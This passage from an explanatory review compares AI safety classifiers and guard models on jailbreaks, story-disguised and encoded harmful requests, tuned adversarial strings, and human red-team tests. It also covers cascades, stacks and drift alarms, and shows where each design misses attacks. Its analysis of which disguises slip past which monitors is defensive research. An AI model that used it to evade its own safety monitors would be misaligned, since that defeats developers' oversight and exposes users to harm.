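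Suppose one threshold gives 0.3% false alarms and 10% misses, and a lower one gives 1% and 5%. The weighted errors are 1.18% and 1.36%, so the formula selects the higher threshold, even though it misses twice as many attacks. The probe must then use that threshold on all nine test sets, seven of which were not used to choose it.

### Reading the results by column

The table shows nine of the 16 classifiers. The first two columns of figures are false-alarm rates and the rest are miss rates, all in per cent.

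| Classifier | Everyday requests | Long harmless prompts | Plain attacks | Long attacks | Escalating conversations | Known jailbreaks | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 14 | 8.7 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 | 13 | 21 | 11 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (judge) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11 | 55 | 27 | 11 | 42 |
| Averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 | 48 |
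| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2.4 | 43 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29 | 3.3 | 36 |
| Window probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26 | 2.4 | 42 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32 | 11 | 28 |
| Highest-token probe | 1.9 | 44 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

Each row shows one classifier's results on the different kinds of input, and each column shows whether a kind of input is hard for nearly every classifier or only for some designs.

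Fifteen of the 16 classifiers missed between 14% and 51% of the stories. The exception, the highest-token probe, missed 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts and 70% of the harmless security conversations. The probe with the next lowest miss rate, 14%, flagged 75% of those conversations. Both probes seem to catch stories mainly by flagging a lot of hacking-related text.

This suggests that judges and probes share a weakness, though the table can't prove that they miss the same stories. The stories do seem harmful. An attack counted as a success only if an automatic grader judged Gemini's reply to the story to be at least as harmful as the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

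The classifiers differ much more on long attacks. The averaging and attention probes missed most of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% and most of the newer probe designs missed under 6%. The weakness is specific to certain designs, and it isn't limited to probes, since Flash Lite, a language model, missed 55%.

The known jailbreaks are plain attacks that someone has altered to get past safeguards, yet the attention probe missed 10% of the plain versions and only 2.4% of the altered ones. Perhaps the alterations leave traces that the probe detects. They made almost no difference for Flash, which missed 8.6% of the plain versions and 8.7% of the altered ones, but they raised the averaging probe's misses from 14% to 70%. So even for the same classifier, a result on plain attacks can overestimate the miss rate for one kind of attack and underestimate it for another.

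Across the 16 classifiers, the rank correlation between misses on plain attacks and misses on attacks disguised as stories is about 0.57, so plain results give some information about disguised ones. Part of this correlation is probably because some classifiers flag text more readily than others. Misses on published jailbreaks were a weaker predictor of misses on stories, with a rank correlation of only about 0.22. These figures are rough because there are only 16 classifiers and many of the probes are variants of one another.

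Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The false-alarm rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1.64%, which suggests that the set held 61 conversations. If so, the window probe raised seven false alarms (11.5%) and the attention probe with long training raised three (4.9%).

### Which changes repaired which column

Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the probes' failures on long attacks, but it is costly. Changing how a probe combines its token scores worked nearly as well without any long training data.

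The highest-token probe has several "heads", each detecting a different sign of harm, and takes the highest-scoring token for each head instead of averaging over the whole prompt. A harmful sentence then counts equally whether it stands alone or inside a million tokens of code. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. The window probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average. One stray token is then less likely to trigger it, and false alarms on long harmless prompts fall from 44% to 1.2%.

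These repairs barely helped with the stories. The attention probe missed 43% of them, the version with long training 36%, and the window probe 42%. Misses on escalating conversations fell a little, from 36% to 29% and 26%. Kramár and colleagues did not train any probe on stories or jailbreaks, so training on them might still help. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

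The AlphaEvolve probe shows that reducing errors on one kind of input can increase them on another. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the final one missed only 28% of stories and 4.8% of long attacks. But it missed 11% of known jailbreaks, over four times as many as the attention probe it started from, and an earlier design from the same search missed 42%. The search did not count errors on jailbreaks, so it could select designs that made more of them.

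The choice of weights matters as much as some of these design changes. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, found the miss rates extremely high and raised the weight to 5. Under the original weights, the AlphaEvolve probe's false alarm rate on everyday requests was only 0.05 points lower, but it missed 24% of plain attacks instead of 10%, 47% of known jailbreaks instead of 11%, and 60% of stories instead of 28%. Disguised harmful prompts evidently scored closer to the threshold than plain ones. Under the same weights, the attention probe tied for third in the overall ranking despite missing 92% of long attacks.

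Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger of the two main judges, did worse than Flash on all five harmful sets and better on all four harmless ones. This matches the pattern in BELLS-O, where a larger judge often behaved like a smaller one with a higher threshold. On the stories, capability does seem to help up to a point, since Flash missed half as many as Flash Lite.

### Guard models that start level

Kramár and colleagues' classifiers already differed on plain attacks, so a cleaner test of whether ordinary results predict results under attack would start with texts that every classifier catches. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with guard models in *GUARDSET-X*. They collected more than 150 safety policies, from platforms' rules to the EU's AI Act, and had language models write texts that break a specific rule, each paired with a harmless text on the same topic. The dataset has over 100,000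 texts in eight fields, including finance, law, education and computer code.

The 19 classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested performed very unevenly across fields on the undisguised texts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70% of the cybersecurity violations but 7.5% of those about computer code. The 1B version had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 against 0.423, which Kang and colleagues present as evidence that size alone doesn't help. But the 1B version's F1 and recall were both close to 50% in every field, roughly what a classifier would get by flagging half of a balanced test set at random.

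For the attack test, Kang and colleagues took the five strongest models and kept only the harmful texts that all five had flagged, so every model started with a miss rate of zero. They then added misleading wording to each text and refined that wording automatically with feedback from models.

| Classifier | Average F1, undisguised | Average recall, undisguised | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
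| WildGuard | 72 | 76 | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 71 | 67 | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 71 | 66 | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 74 | 70 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 75 | 70 | 92.8% |

The models' average F1 scores across 12 datasets are within four points of each other, and the model with the highest average did worst under attack. Recall is a slightly better guide, because WildGuard had the highest recall and also did best under attack. WildGuard also tends to flag more harmless text than the other models, so an attacker has to change a harmful text more before WildGuard lets it through.

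Ordinary results were no better a guide to results under attack when broken down by field. LLM Guard caught 74% of the undisguised texts that broke rules from the EU's data protection law and 76% of those about finance. After the attack, it missed 99% of the data protection texts and 33% of the finance texts.

A miss rate depends on which side of the threshold each harmful text falls, not how far away it is. Suppose two classifiers have a threshold of 0.5, and one scores every harmful text at 0.55 while the other scores them all at 0.95. Neither misses any. If an attack lowers every score by 0.2, the first classifier misses all the harmful texts, while the second still catches them because their scores only fall to 0.75.

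Distance from the threshold may also explain why severe harms were harder to disguise. Among the texts based on the AI Act, the guard models resisted attacks much better on practices the law bans than on subjects it regulates less strictly, such as bias in insurance. WildGuard missed almost none of the texts about banned practices. Kang and colleagues suggest that severe harms have a clearer meaning and that developers train less on the milder ones. The result is reassuring because developers most need to catch the worst requests, but the comparison covers only one of the eight fields.

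### New prompts, disguised prompts or doubtful labels

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Young suggests that the models may have overfit to public benchmarks, or even been trained on them, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

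The new prompts were unpublished, but Young also disguised most of them as research or corporate business, so a guard model could fail on them because they are new, because they are disguised, or both. The public prompts help a little in separating these explanations, since they include disguised requests too. Averaged over the models, the miss rate was 8% to 24% on plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench and about 45% on two public collections of jailbreaks. So disguise lowers detection considerably even when the prompts have been public for years.

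The accuracy figures also depend on the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard model that never flagged anything would score 31 points lower on the new set without having learned the public one. The mix alone doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because its published figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

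Some of the new labels are debatable. One example of a new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A security trainee could ask the same thing, so a guard model could reasonably classify it as safe. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators (κ = 0.89), but annotators who know that a prompt is supposed to be an attack may agree for that reason.

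Young recommends choosing guard models by how little they lose on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B does best by that measure, falling only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but its score was already low. It classified half of the harmful prompts correctly and labeled only 12.5% as safe, so it apparently gave no readable verdict on more than a third of them. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that Young calls "helpful mode". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on the same prompts with and without attacks, also warns against relying on relative losses. It treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as "related but separate system properties", because a system that starts out weak may lose less under attack.

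In Young's data, at least seven of the ten guard models misclassified each of 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests framed as research. If the models had erred independently at their overall rates, seven or more would have misclassified about 140 of the 935 harmful prompts. Part of the excess probably comes from pooling easy and hard prompts, but most of the hard ones are disguised requests.

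### One weak spot among many attacks

A classifier can have a good average over many kinds of attack and still fail completely on one. *TRACE* includes harmful requests altered in ten ways, in English and Chinese. It gives separate results for one of the ten, in which the attacker encodes the request so that a reader has to decode it first.

| Guard model | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts |
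|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 15.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 47.3 |

PolyGuard has the highest F1 on all prompts (91.2) and nearly the lowest on encoded ones. An attacker who knew this would send encoded requests, and PolyGuard's overall score would not predict how well it caught them. WildGuard scores zero on encoded prompts despite being by far the most robust model in Kang and colleagues' test, so robustness to one kind of attack is evidently a poor predictor of robustness to another.

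The higher scores in the last column are less impressive than they look. The 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma both have an F1 of 47.3 on the encoded prompts, probably because both flagged every prompt. If so, about 31% of the encoded prompts are labeled harmful, and Qwen3Guard did worse than a classifier that flags everything, while Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better.

Only 31% of the prompts are labeled harmful, which is strangely low for a set made by encoding harmful requests. Three language models labeled the prompts by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode some of them. If so, some of the "safe" labels are wrong, and scores on this set are less reliable than the others in the benchmark. An encoded request does harm only if the protected model can decode it, so the main concern is a small guard model in front of a much more capable chatbot.

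Whether an attack on one classifier also defeats others seems to depend on the kind of attack. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports on 22 harmful texts with added strings that an automated search tuned against one small classifier.

That classifier, DeBERTa, scored most of them at about 0.01, like ordinary safe text. Llama Guard gave the same texts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for safe text, so the strings that fooled DeBERTa did not fool Llama Guard. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested only 22 texts, too few to show how often this happens. Stories aren't tuned to one classifier's scores. They change how a person or a model would read the request, so they plausibly carry over from one classifier to another much more often, as the column of story results suggests.

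### How much effort a miss rate assumes

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of Kramár and colleagues' stories in a single attempt. In a separate experiment, Kramár and colleagues gave an attacking model ten turns at each of 100 harmful requests. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini's reply was harmful. Ten turns with this feedback were less effective than repeating the first attempt ten times. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions helped more, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

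A 26% success rate per attempt doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every request had the same 26% chance, ten independent attempts would succeed for 95% of the requests. If 26 of the 100 requests always worked and the rest never did, ten attempts would still succeed for only 26%. The true figure lies somewhere between, and testing each request once can't show where. The miss rates on stories are therefore best read as a minimum for an attacker who retries.

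*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. The testers found none for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or the more recent Claude and GPT models. When they find none, the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost, and a better method than theirs could still be cheaper. The leaderboard also tests whole AI systems, so the cost reflects a model's own refusals as well as any classifiers around it.

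## Whether combining or monitoring classifiers catches more

When a classifier misses too much, the usual remedy is to add another one. The benefit depends on how many of the existing classifier's misses the new one blocks:

reduction in miss rate = p × (share of the existing classifier's misses that the new one blocks)

where p is the existing classifier's miss rate. Correlated errors shrink the benefit, but it disappears only if the new classifier blocks nothing that the old one lets through. On BELLS-O's plain prompts, gpt-oss-120b caught 23 of the 56 prompts that Qwen3Guard missed. Blocking whatever either of them flags would cut the miss rate from 5.1% to 3.0%.

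A developer can also catch more by lowering the threshold of its existing classifier, without extra computation. So adding a second classifier is worthwhile only if the pair catches more than the first would alone at the same false-alarm rate.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, which uses two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, the input counts as harmless.
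- If the score is between t₀ and t₁, the language model decides.
- If the score is at or above t₁, the input counts as harmful.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more inputs to the language model, which raises the cost. The best cascade using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it called Flash for fewer than 10% of inputs.

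It may seem odd that a cascade can beat the language model it consults. These invented counts show how it can happen.

| Of 1,000 inputs | Probe's errors | Language model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80 uncertain inputs | 20 | 10 |
| 920 other inputs | 6 | 10 |
| All inputs | 26 | 20 |

The cascade makes 16 errors, 10 by the language model on the uncertain inputs and 6 by the probe on the rest. It beats the language model alone because the probe makes fewer errors on the inputs it keeps than the language model would. That is plausible for Gemini, since the window probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%. It also explains why the error rose again when Kramár and colleagues sent Flash more inputs than the best cascade did.

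The gain in accuracy is uncertain, though. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the true order of the cascade, the probe and Flash could be different. The intervals are also rough, because Kramár and colleagues approximated the cascade's error as a weighted average of the probe's and Flash's overall errors. Such an average can never be lower than both, so it leaves out the improvement a cascade can make over either classifier alone. They also plotted the cascade's results for many thresholds on the test data, so the lowest point on the curve is probably a little too low by chance.

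Kramár and colleagues write that the cascade also missed fewer attacks than Flash, but the plot they cite shows only the weighted error, which includes false alarms.

The cost saving is much less doubtful, although its exact size is unclear. A fiftieth of the cost would mean sending about 2% of inputs to Flash, if those inputs were of average length. The paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

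### Cascades against human attackers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a cascade by asking people to find a single method that would make a protected Claude model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

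| System | Vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1 |
| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage cascade of such classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.28 |

The oldest system combined two classifiers, but each checked only half of the exchange. Testers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer, so that neither half looked harmful alone. A newer system with one classifier that checked both halves seems to have done better. The evidence is thin, however, because if the two systems were equally good, the newer one would still look at least this much better about a quarter of the time.

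In the cascade, a smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Its false alarms use computing time but don't cause refusals, so it can flag generously. The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier, though a newer, more efficient large model alone accounts for a threefold reduction. The vulnerability rate stayed the same, so the protection was no stronger. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked across the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

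The final system screens exchanges with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier. It would have refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and used over 40 times less compute than the single classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours across the whole study, and this system had the lowest vulnerability rate of those tested. Nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

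The best evidence that a combination can catch more comes from a fixed set of jailbreaks, on which the probe and the language-model classifier together beat either one alone. The human tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from combining the two.

### Stacks in which any member can block

Alotaibi and Ahmed got much worse results from a stack. They ran their seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B in a fixed order, starting with the checks that needed the least compute, and any one safeguard could block a prompt. They then ran the automated attack against the whole stack, with three attempts at each of 100 harmful requests.

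For comparison, they predicted each result by counting the requests that had succeeded against every member in the separate tests. Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts got a harmful reply.

| Stack | Harmful replies, measured | Harmful replies, predicted | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and odd-string statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt encouraging refusal | 76% | 67% | 73% |
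| Odd-string statistic and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs beat its better member, which is unsurprising because several of these safeguards had blocked almost nothing when all seven were tested on the same prompts. The six-member stack beat its best member by 7 points, less than the 17 points predicted from the separate tests. Adding the guard model reduced harmful replies to 2%, about the same as using the guard model alone. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for the best one alone and a predicted 1.3%.

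Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, chance in the attack could explain most of it. The prediction treats a request as blocked if either of two separate searches happened to fail. Suppose someone ran the attack twice against Vicuna with no safeguard at all. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and the correlation between runs is 0.62, so both would succeed on

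0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. This is also the prediction for two of the pairs in the table. Separate tests can therefore make even useless safeguards look as if they protect each other, and testing the assembled stack avoids the problem.

The guard model's strong result also depended on the attack. In a second experiment, a language model rewrote the requests after reading Vicuna's replies. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 in the original search, yet the guard model let through 19% of attempts instead of 3%. The system prompt encouraging refusal let through 7% instead of 75%, although a longer search might have got past it more often.

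A developer doesn't know which attack will come, and a safeguard that looks useless against one may be the strongest against another. This is a better argument for layers than anything in the table. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the second attack only against individual safeguards, so they did not test whether a stack would keep both strengths.

### The cost in false refusals

Layers also block harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counted every prompt that a filter blocked or Vicuna refused.

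| Safeguards | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Strictest single safeguard (the system prompt) | 39% |
| Seven, if their refusals overlapped completely | 39% |
| Seven, adding up the refusals each made alone | 60% |
| Seven, if their refusals were independent | 81% |
| Seven, assembled and tested | 83% |

When the classifiers in a stack make the same errors, the stack misses more harmful prompts but refuses fewer harmless ones than if they erred on different prompts.

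The members' refusals overlap less than the gap between 60% and 81% suggests, because the 81% figure is calculated as if all refusals were independent and so includes Vicuna's own 8% seven times. If every safeguard inherits those refusals and only the additional ones are independent, the total is about 68%. The remaining overlap lowers it by 8 points, to 60%.

The assembled stack lost even that advantage, because it refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Adding up the separate refusals predicts what the stack will refuse only if each safeguard behaves the same in the stack as it does alone. The system prompt and the aggregator both change how Vicuna answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then also read a changed model state.

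The stack refused 398 of 400 borderline but harmless prompts in a separate set. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline prompts, so most users would see lower refusal rates. But without the guard model, six safeguards cut harmful replies only from 74% to 57%, while raising refusals on the matched harmless prompts from 8% to 82%.

### Why the cascade and the stack gave different results

In a cascade, a more accurate classifier decides the uncertain cases, so it can correct the probe's mistakes on them. In a stack, a block by any classifier is final, so each one adds its false alarms to the total. Blocking on any flag therefore works well with a few accurate classifiers and badly with many weak ones.

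The inputs also differed. Kramár and colleagues measured their cascade on fixed test sets whose prompts were not chosen to defeat the combination, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack kept searching for prompts that got past the whole stack.

A cascade also has a weakness under attack that a stack lacks, because the language model never receives an input that the probe scores below t₀. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the middle-layer probe blocked prompts that scored above −5.2. The attack reworded harmful prompts, which lowered their scores by 66 on average, and none of the reworded prompts scored above −10.5. If that probe had been the first stage of a cascade with t₀ above −10.5, the language model would have received none of these prompts.

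Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by setting the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, which is why the first stage passes on up to 10% of traffic. The method protects against attacks that resemble the earlier ones, and the 1,700 hours of human testing suggest it can hold up reasonably well against new attempts by people.

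### Alarms for changed scores

After launch, a company rarely has labels for its live traffic, so its classifier can get worse without anyone noticing. One response is to watch the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests an alarm that compares the most recent scores with a reference set:

D = the largest gap, over all scores s, between the share of recent scores up to s and the share of reference scores up to s

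If 30 of the last 100 texts score higher than every text in the reference set, D is at least 0.3. The alarm is triggered when D exceeds a limit chosen using streams of harmless prompts.

The experiment sent each of four classifiers 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. It covered 800 combinations of classifier, type of text, window size and random seed. The alarm eventually sounded in every run, but it worked correctly in only 86.8%, because in the others it also sounded too early or on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs to sound.

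The 86.8% measures detection of changed scores, not lost accuracy. Most of the new texts were harmful, so a perfect classifier would have given them high scores and set off the alarm too. A successful attack makes harmful texts score like harmless ones, which can keep the alarm from going off. When the stream contained the 22 texts with strings tuned against DeBERTa, the alarm on DeBERTa's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

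Ordinary variety in traffic can cause false alarms. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of general prompts, code, creative writing and longer conversations, all of which DeBERTa scored as safe. Using a sample of the same mixture to set the alarm limit reduced the rate to 2.6%.

In a simulation, about 20% of the traffic also had to change for the alarm to detect the change 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed only 4% of the traffic to change, but took about 930 inputs to detect it. Harmful requests are rare in most chatbots' traffic, so either alarm is better suited to detecting a broad change in use than a few determined attackers.

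### Disagreement between classifiers

A company can also run two classifiers and investigate when their scores differ. The same study used tuned strings to make DeBERTa score 49 harmful texts as safe. Llama Guard's scores differed from DeBERTa's by enough to raise an alarm on 37 of them (75.5%). Random strings of the same length raised the alarm 12% of the time, so it mostly responded to the attack rather than to odd text.

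A disagreement alarm works only if the attack fools one classifier and not the other. In another test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 50 harmful prompts, and the alarm sounded for one. Both models had rated the prompts as harmful, with average scores of about 0.8, so the alarm's silence would have done no harm. But it would also have stayed silent if both models had wrongly given the prompts similar low scores. On BELLS-O, the alarm would have missed the 33 harmful prompts that both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b let through.

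An attacker who knows about both classifiers can try to fool both at once. The study gave an automated attack access to two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, and by the end both versions scored the text as safe for 11 of 20 prompts. At least one version had already scored some of those 11 as safe before the attack. Of the 13 prompts that both versions flagged at first, the attack succeeded on 6.

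### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to estimate from a classifier's own activations whether it is following its owner's policy, which score alarms and disagreement alarms do not directly measure. The activations may still represent features of a text that the model learned to detect in its general training but that its verdict ignores. Sandoval and Topcu train small probes on examples labelled under the owner's policy to predict the probability that a verdict is wrong, and reverse the verdict if that probability exceeds one half.

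One probe monitors "safe" verdicts and another monitors "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict is always a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is always a false alarm, so the signs of an error differ between the two. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a single shared probe did in all 60 paired comparisons.

| Guard model and dataset | Share of its misses caught | Harmless items blocked, before | Harmless items blocked, after |
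|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

In three of the six rows, the probes caught more harmful items and also reduced false alarms, which lowering a threshold cannot do. In the other three, including both rows for Beaver, false alarms rose. Sandoval and Topcu also tried probes that used only the guard model's score. These caught a smaller share of the misses in every test, by 9 to 49 points, so the activations contained useful information that the score did not.

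The "policy" here is a set of labels that GPT-5-Nano produced by applying written rules. These labels agreed well, but not perfectly, with the datasets' human labels (κ of 0.84 and 0.77), and the probes learn GPT-5-Nano's mistakes along with its policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against the human labels instead, agreement fell in two of the six cases, both of which had a guard model that started out closer to the human labels than GPT-5-Nano was.

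The same estimates can drive an alarm that counts the probably wrong "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately and sounds when either count stays above its usual level. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding harmful material from categories they had left out of the probes' training. The alarm detected all ten categories in all ten runs, and the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic at detection. The alarm also sounded in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic.

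A plain alarm on the guard model's scores, similar to the one described earlier, also detected all 100 changes, though slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic. It raised no false alarms in the 90 unchanged runs. The probes therefore offer no clear advantage for detection alone.

The advantage of probes is that a company can update them cheaply. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled 300 recent items, retrained the probes and checked them on 300 others, with up to four attempts. In 79 of 100 cases, the updated probes were within 5 points of the earlier standard both for harmful items caught and for harmless items blocked.

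Many of these repairs may have changed little. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harmful items than the old probes, and the median gain was 1.4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of a single measurement (3 to 7 points).

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the guard model in only one of the cases that the probes could not repair. Fine-tuning raised its detection rate by about 6 points, but in four of five training runs it also blocked too many harmless items. After the probe was retrained on the fine-tuned model, all five runs met the standard.
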